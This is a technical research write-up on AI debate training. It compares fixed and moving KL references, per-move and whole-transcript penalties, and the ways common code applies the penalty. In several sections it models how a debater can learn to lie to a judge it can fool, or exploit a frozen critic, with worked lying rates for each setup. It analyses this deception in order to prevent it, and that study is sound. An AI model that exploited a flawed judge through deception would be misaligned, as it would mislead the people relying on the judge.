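### A moving reference against a frozen opponent

The convergence argument assumes that both players keep learning. Kubicek and colleagues used their programs, which keep training during a game, to test what happens when only one player keeps learning. Such a program starts from the current position and must guess what the opponent has done so far. The Bayesian approach, a common one, assumes that the opponent has followed the strategy the program learned before the game.

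The main example is a version of matching pennies in which Bob picks heads or tails first, without showing Alice. Alice wins 1 if both show heads, 2 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads two thirds of the time. When Alice trains further, Bob has already chosen, so she treats his coin as a random draw from his earlier strategy. If that strategy shows heads slightly less than two thirds of the time, her best response is always to show tails. But if Bob expected this, he would always show heads, and she would win nothing.

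Kubicek and colleagues ran the experiment on this game and on rock-paper-scissors, starting from strategies with exploitability below 0.02. Further training kept play near the equilibrium when the reference was fixed, but when the reference moved, play drifted to the best response, which an opponent can fully exploit.

By the repeated-update formula, a small error in Bob's strategy can move Alice far from Nash play when the reference moves. Suppose Bob's earlier strategy shows heads 66% of the time, so tails earns Alice 0.02 more than heads. With τ = 0.2 and a reference fixed at the Nash strategy, she shows tails 35.6% of the time instead of 33.3%, and can still guarantee herself 0.64, compared with the game's value of 0.67. After 50 rounds with a moving reference, she shows tails 98.7% of the time and can guarantee herself only about 0.01.

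They also tried a safer setup, the resolving gadget. Before play starts from the position, the opponent can either play it out or take a fixed payoff based on what the position was worth to them under the original strategy. If the program trains itself into an exploitable strategy, the opponent will play on, so the program learns to avoid such strategies. In the experiment, exploitability rose at first, while the program was learning how the opponent would choose, and then stayed low.

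A moving reference would also make it easier for a prover to specialize in exploiting a frozen critic's weaknesses. But a moving reference is better for testing how exploitable the critic is, because the tester wants to find the strongest attack.

### Which guarantees hold in practice

*NashPG* considers an idealized method that runs magnetic mirror descent until it converges, makes the result the new magnet and repeats. It proves that each round brings play strictly closer to equilibrium until play reaches it. With KL divergence, the proof also requires the game to have an interior Nash equilibrium.

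The practical algorithm in *NashPG* has no formal guarantee. The game's equilibria may not be interior, the algorithm applies the penalty at each decision rather than to complete plans, and it ends each round after a set number of updates whether or not play has settled. R-NaD has the same gap between theory and practice, since its guarantee assumes that the players solve each round exactly.

In tests on seven games, NashPG never diverged at the chosen temperature of 0.2, and it usually ended with lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet. In direct matches it beat that method at two-player poker, but the two were about equal at Liar's Dice and Battleship. A strong penalty moved the equilibrium away from Nash play when the reference was fixed, and increased the number of rounds needed to reach Nash play when the reference moved.

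R-NaD often kept up with NashPG early on but then stopped improving. Replacing R-NaD's learning rule with PPO greatly narrowed the gap in the larger games, so its weakness there seems to come from how it learns within each round rather than from moving the reference.

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) has another source of error, because its players train partly on imagined games, which a neural network generates after learning the rules from real ones. Holeček and Lisý prove that the players converge to a Nash equilibrium if the learned model matches the game's structure perfectly and stays fixed, and the players follow R-NaD exactly. They note that the practical algorithm only approximates each of these assumptions.

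The learned model often saved a lot of data. In tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, R-NaD with imagined games reached the same exploitability as ordinary R-NaD with about a quarter as many real moves. But in Leduc poker, the default version did worse than ordinary R-NaD because the model hadn't learned to deal the cards correctly. Debaters trained on a learned imitation of a human judge would face a similar risk, since moving the reference would take them toward the equilibrium of the game as judged by the imitation, with whatever errors it makes.

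### Reference resets in language-model training

Most alignment training keeps the reference fixed. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that developers almost always use the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. But some developers now replace the reference during training, usually to keep the model improving rather than to reach an equilibrium.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes resetting the reference while training a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rewards came from programs that checked the model's answers to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. As the model moved away from its reference, the KL penalty came to dominate the training objective, and the updates became smaller. When scores on held-out problems stalled or fell, the team made a recent copy of the model the new reference and restarted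 the optimizer, which tracks past updates.

Scores fell near the end of the first stage of training, then began to improve again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Over all the stages, the model gained 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Resets were only part of the reason for these gains, since the team also added data, changed the rewards and sampled more answers per problem in later stages.

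The rewards in this project favored correct answers, which is the case where moving the reference helps. If the judge can be fooled, the same reset would let a debater keep improving at deception.

### Between fixed and moving

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, which is that a fixed reference keeps training stable but may limit how far the model can adapt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, with an implicit KL penalty. Researchers have tried several ways to update its reference:

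- **Resets between stages.** *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains a model on easy, medium and hard examples in turn and resets the reference after each stage.
- **Slow averaging.** *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) compares periodic resets with a version that moves the reference slightly toward the model at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the update as new reference = α × current model + (1 − α) × old reference, with α between 0 and 1.
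- **Earlier checkpoints.** *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024), which concerns image generators, draws the reference from copies saved during training, because always using the latest copy made training unstable.

Slow averaging delays the loss of an honest reference but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the averaging is applied to the log-odds of lying, which averaging a network's weights only approximates. If the model reaches its new equilibrium between updates, each update has a fraction α of the effect of a full reset. With α = 0.1, the debater in the earlier table would take 100 updates instead of 10 resets to reach a lying rate of 89%.

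A second, permanent anchor does prevent it. Suppose Alice pays a penalty with temperature τ for leaving the moving reference and another with temperature σ for leaving the original model x₀. Once the moving reference has caught up with her strategy, its penalty no longer affects her choice. What remains is

x(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp(Q(a)/σ),

the usual formula for a fixed reference at temperature σ. The moving reference steadies training along the way, and only the permanent anchor determines where training ends.

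With σ = 0.1 and the reference that is honest 95% of the time, if the judge favors the lie by 0.05, the lying rate stays at 8% however many rounds follow. If the judge favors the truth by 0.05, the rate stays at 3.1% instead of falling to zero. With σ = 0.02, the two rates are 39% and 0.4%. The permanent anchor therefore brings back the tradeoff between limiting lies under a bad judge and reaching full honesty under a good one.

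Developers could also test each new model on questions with known answers before making it the reference. If the lying rate on a topic rises from one round to the next, the judge may favor lies there, and another reset would make the problem worse. They would have to check topics separately, because the overall lying rate can fall even as lying increases on a few topics. Early increases would be hard to detect, since distinguishing a lying rate of 8% from 5% takes about 1,000 answers from each model.

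## Does it matter whether the penalty applies to each move or to the whole transcript?

Developers can penalize a debater for how far its complete transcripts depart from the reference, or treat each move as a separate choice with its own penalty. For any given debater, the per-move penalties add up to the transcript penalty, but the two methods lead to different equilibria. Under either method, a longer debate can contain many more lies.

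### Plans, decisions and the chain rule

A player who faces ten situations with two possible moves in each has 1,024 complete plans to choose from, but a behavioral strategy, the kind language models play, needs only ten probabilities, one for each situation. Sokota and colleagues note that any mixture of plans has a behavioral strategy that produces the same play, and vice versa, as long as players remember what they have seen and done. The two descriptions allow the same behavior, but they suggest different penalties.

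To compare the penalties, let Alice's moves be a₁, …, a_n, and let h_t be everything she has seen before move t. She plays a_t with probability π(a_t|h_t), and her reference does so with probability π₀(a_t|h_t). The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of all her moves and all of Bob's. If the reference took her place, Bob's factors would stay the same, so they cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

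ln(transcript's probability under π / its probability under π₀) = Σ ln( π(a_t|h_t) / π₀(a_t|h_t) ).

Averaging over the debates that Alice actually plays gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL of the whole transcript = expected sum over t of KL(π(·|h_t)‖π₀(·|h_t)).

The KL divergence over a whole transcript equals the expected sum of the divergences at each move. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states this rule for the tokens of a language model. For example, suppose the reference opens with the truth half the time and, when it does, goes on to prove it correctly 10% of the time. A debater that always does both has a divergence of ln 2 on the first move and ln 10 on the second. The sum is ln 20, which is also the divergence for the whole transcript, because the reference produces that transcript one time in 20. Situations the debater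 never reaches add nothing to the total, however much its moves there would differ from the reference's.

### Why the equilibria differ

Although the totals agree, Alice's first move affects which penalties she incurs later. She takes this into account under a whole-transcript penalty but ignores it in an agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE). The two equilibria can therefore differ at a fixed temperature, as well as in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

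Suppose Alice opens with the truth or a lie, and her reference does each half the time. The lie needs no support. The truth needs a proof, which the reference gets right 10% of the time. With a correct proof, the truth earns 0.2 more than the lie, and with a botched one it earns 0.2 less. Let τ = 0.1. (The figures in this example, and those for the other small games below, are worked out here and don't come from a cited work.)

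The second move is the same under both penalties, because nothing follows it. After opening with the truth, Alice's odds of a correct proof are (0.1/0.9) × e⁴, or about 6 to 1, so she proves it correctly 86% of the time. Opening with the truth therefore earns her 0.143 more on average than opening with the lie.

In the AQRE, only this affects her first move. Her odds of lying are e^(−1.43), so she opens with the lie 19% of the time. Under the whole-transcript penalty, she also takes into account the penalty on the proof. Being right 86% of the time instead of 10% has a KL divergence of 1.58, which lowers her payoff by 0.158. The truth is now worth 0.015 less than the lie, so she lies 54% of the time.

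The whole-transcript penalty discourages whichever answer needs the more unusual continuation, so it doesn't always cause more lies. If we swap the two answers, the truth needs no support and the lie needs a convincing invented source, which the reference supplies 10% of the time. Alice then opens with the lie 81% of the time in the AQRE and 46% under the whole-transcript penalty.

### Dilated entropy

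The same difference appears when the reference is uniform and the penalty becomes an entropy bonus. Suppose Alice can tell the truth in one sentence or choose a lie, which she must then support with one of nine equally good stories. The truth earns 0.2 more than a lie, and τ = 0.1. In the AQRE, she first chooses between two options, so her odds of lying are e⁻², and she lies 12% of the time. In the QRE over plans, she has one honest plan and nine dishonest ones, so her odds of lying are nine times higher, and she lies 55% of the time.

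Dilated entropy gives a way to find this QRE without listing plans. It weights the entropy at each decision by the probability that Alice's own moves lead there. If every decision otherwise has the same weight, the equilibrium with this bonus is the QRE over plans, a result that Sokota and colleagues use. In the example, the lie leads to a choice among nine stories, which is worth a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.22, slightly more than the 0.2 that honesty earns.

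The result depends on counting plans as the same if they differ only in situations Alice never reaches. If we counted the honest plan as nine plans, one for each story she would have told had she lied, she would again lie 12% of the time. An AQRE depends on how the rules divide the game into moves. If Alice chose whether to lie and which story to tell in a single move, she would have ten options and would lie 55% of the time. A whole-transcript KL penalty toward a fixed language model avoids both problems, because the model gives each complete text the same probability however we divide it.

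Dilated entropy weights the penalty at each decision by the probability of reaching it, counting only the player's own moves. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) introduces a bidilated version, which also counts the opponent's moves and chance. If Bob challenges one claim in ten, the bidilated penalty counts Alice's reply to a challenge a tenth as much as the dilated penalty does. Developers get the bidilated weighting when they average penalties over sampled debates, because a reply appears only if Bob issued the challenge.

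But it also means that Bob's moves affect Alice's penalty, and hers affect his. The earlier proof that there is only one equilibrium holds only if neither player can do this. Sokota and colleagues describe an objective, MiniMaxEnt, that makes the game zero-sum again by subtracting each player's entropy bonus from the opponent's payoff. With KL penalties, the same change would add Bob's penalty to Alice's payoff, as in the changed reward of regularized Nash dynamics. In a debate, that would reward her for luring him into unusual replies, whether or not they helped the judge.

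### How length affects lying

Now suppose Alice makes N moves, and her reference policy states a falsehood on each one independently with probability 1%. Even one falsehood loses her the whole margin Δ, whatever Bob does, and Δ/τ = 2.

Under a whole-transcript penalty, the odds formula applies to complete debates. The reference has no slips with probability 0.99^N, so

Alice's odds of lying = [(1 − 0.99^N) / 0.99^N] × e⁻².

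We compute the AQRE by working backward from the last move. Let V be the probability that she doesn't slip after the current move. A truthful move now is worth ΔV, since it helps only if she doesn't slip later. Her odds of slipping on this move are therefore (1/99) × e^(−2V). On the last move, V is 1. On each earlier move, V is the next move's V times the chance that she doesn't slip on that next move.

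| Moves | Reference slips at least once | Alice lies, whole-transcript penalty | Alice lies, AQRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% | 15% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 95% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.8% |

A penalty that leaves few lies in a short debate therefore fails almost completely in a long one. In the AQRE, this happens because Alice has little incentive to be truthful early on. At the start of a 500-move debate, she has only an 18% chance of avoiding every later slip, so a truthful first move is worth 18% of the margin. She slips on that move 0.70% of the time, compared with 0.14% on the last. Mistakes were also most common early in the count-up game. Under the whole-transcript penalty, a truthful first move also commits her to the penalty for being careful over another 499 moves. That move is worth only 2% of the margin, and she slips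 0.96% of the time, almost as often as her reference policy.

We can work backward here because the result depends only on Alice's own moves. Sokota and colleagues point out that in games with hidden information, the value of a decision can depend on how players chose their earlier moves. If Bob can't tell whether a claim is true, he can't work out what a challenge is worth without knowing how often Alice lies. We then have to solve for all the decisions together.

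### How far the temperature must fall

To keep the share of debates with a lie below some target ℓ under the whole-transcript penalty, we set the odds formula equal to ℓ/(1 − ℓ) and solve for the temperature:

τ = Δ / [ ln((1 − 0.99^N)/0.99^N) + ln((1 − ℓ)/ℓ) ].

For long debates, the first logarithm is close to 0.01N, so the temperature has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. In the AQRE, it can fall much more slowly. If lies are rare, V stays close to 1 and each move has a slip probability of about e^(−Δ/τ)/99. Over N moves these add up to about N times as much, so Δ/τ has to grow only like ln N. With Δ = 0.2, these are the highest temperatures that keep lies out of 99% of debates:

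| Moves | Whole-transcript penalty | AQRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.022 |

The difference is large because an entirely truthful transcript of 10,000 moves is extremely unlikely under the reference. When the penalty applies to the whole transcript, the reward has to outweigh Alice's penalty for all of that improbability at once. In the AQRE, the reward only has to outweigh the penalty on one move at a time.

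### Does one slip really decide the debate?

The figures depend heavily on the assumption that a single slip loses the margin. Suppose instead that the judge forgives one slip, and Alice loses the margin Δ only if she makes a second. Under the whole-transcript penalty, she then loses it in 5% of 100-move debates instead of 19%, and in 77% of 500-move debates instead of 95%. But 48% of the 100-move debates contain a single, unpunished slip.

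Lying is more common when the judge misses some lies. If the judge notices each lie only 10% of the time, and Alice loses Δ when the judge notices at least one, 56% of her 100-move debates contain a lie, close to the 63% under the reference policy.

If every slip lowers the debater's payoff by a further Δ, the two penalties give the same result, because a slip no longer changes what later moves are worth. Alice then slips on 0.14% of her moves throughout, so 13% of 100-move debates and about half of 500-move debates contain a lie. A reward for each claim could penalize every slip in this way. A single verdict at the end can't, because further slips don't lower the payoff of a debater who has already lost.

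The reference's lies may not be independent either. A model that starts a debate honestly may tend to stay honest, and one that has told a lie may go on defending it. If the reference lies in 30% of debates regardless of their length, Alice lies in 5.5% of them under the whole-transcript penalty, also regardless of length. Developers can check this by sampling complete debates from the reference and counting those with no false claim. This count is more informative than an error rate per claim.

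### Convergence with updates at each move

Language-model training updates the probabilities at each token, and the convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent doesn't cover updates of this kind. Sokota and colleagues tested separate updates at each decision in the four small games described earlier, the largest of which has only 9,300 positions where a player has to act. They used a uniform magnet and a step size of a tenth of the temperature, and compared the learned strategies with AQREs calculated by a separate program, Gambit. The strategies approached the AQRE in every game at every temperature tested. The distance sometimes rose, but over many steps it fell roughly exponentially. Updates at each decision also converged with the MiniMaxEnt objective, which counts later penalties.

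Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved a convergence result for a related algorithm, QFR, that learns from sampled games. Many earlier methods estimate what a move is worth by dividing by the probability of reaching the decision, so the estimates vary wildly when that probability is tiny. QFR avoids the division, and its bidilated penalty doesn't need one either. The proof requires every player to keep exploring and uses larger steps for later decisions than for earlier ones, so that early choices change slowly while later ones adapt.

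After T updates, with high probability, at least one of the strategies so far has a divergence from the regularized equilibrium of at most about 1/√T, times a constant that depends on the game. This best-iterate convergence doesn't guarantee that the latest strategy is close to that equilibrium. Liu and colleagues suggest finding a good strategy by calculating exploitability regularly, which isn't possible for debates in natural language. Their experiments used the same step size everywhere, which the theorem doesn't cover, but QFR still reached lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent in the same four small games.

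Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* that the latest strategy converges too. A player's payoff is not a concave function of the probabilities at each decision, so gradient training might get stuck at a poor strategy. But the payoff is concave in the probabilities of whole sequences of moves, and they show that, with enough exploration, this rules out poor strategies where training could get stuck. The players then reach an approximate Nash equilibrium if training adds a bidilated penalty and they take turns updating, with one learning faster than the other.

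The number of updates grows as a polynomial in several quantities, including 2 to the power of the game's depth, which is about 10³⁰ for a game with 100 moves. Kalogiannis and Farina note that this is still polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree of even a short debate is far too large for this guarantee to help. Their theorem also assumes that each situation has its own adjustable probabilities, whereas a language model uses the same weights in every situation.

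Both theorems use updates at each move, but the penalties they cover include later moves, so the theorems are about whole-transcript equilibria, not the AQRE.

### Where training code puts the penalty

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common ways to apply the penalty. Training from human feedback with proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually subtracts it from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. GRPO, which Rad and colleagues analyzed, adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly.

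When the penalty is part of the reward, each token's update depends on what follows it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives formulas for whole-sequence and token-level penalties. The whole-sequence penalty multiplies each token's update by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, while the token-level penalty uses only the token's own log-ratio. If training converges, the whole-sequence formula leads to the whole-transcript equilibrium and the token-level formula leads to the AQRE.

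Code that puts the penalty in the loss often computes neither. It estimates the divergence from sampled tokens and differentiates the estimate, but ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which tokens it samples. Tang and Munos worked out the consequences for two common estimates:

- **The log-ratio itself (K1).** Its gradient averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise.
- **A less noisy version (K3), used in GRPO.** It pulls the model toward the reference at each token, but with the two distributions in the KL divergence reversed.

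They found code or pseudocode with these problems in GRPO and in open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct. The next table applies each method to the earlier example, where the truth needs a proof, with τ = 0.1. The results are for training that reaches the method's equilibrium, and they leave out GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

| Method | What it penalizes | Alice opens with the lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
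| K1 in the reward | The whole transcript | 54% |
| Correct token-level gradient | Each move | 19% |
| K3 in the loss | Each move, with KL reversed | 28% |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing, on average | 0% |

The last row looks best only because the judge in this example favors a well-proved truth. If the judge favored the lie, a debater without an effective penalty would always lie. Noise can also disrupt training. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, K1 in the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths, and K3 in the reward made it collapse. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. The models trained without an opponent, so these experiments don't show which placement would make debaters more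 honest.

The reversed divergence also changes how well a low temperature works. For a single choice, Tang and Munos give the best strategy as

x(a) = τx₀(a) / (λ − Q(a)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. There is no exponential in this formula, so as the temperature falls, the lying rate falls only in proportion to it. In the two-answer debate with Δ = 0.2 and a reference that lies 30% of the time, the debater lies 11% of the time at τ = 0.1, compared with 5.5% by the odds formula. At τ = 0.01, it still lies 1.4% of the time, whereas the odds formula gives less than one lie in a billion answers.
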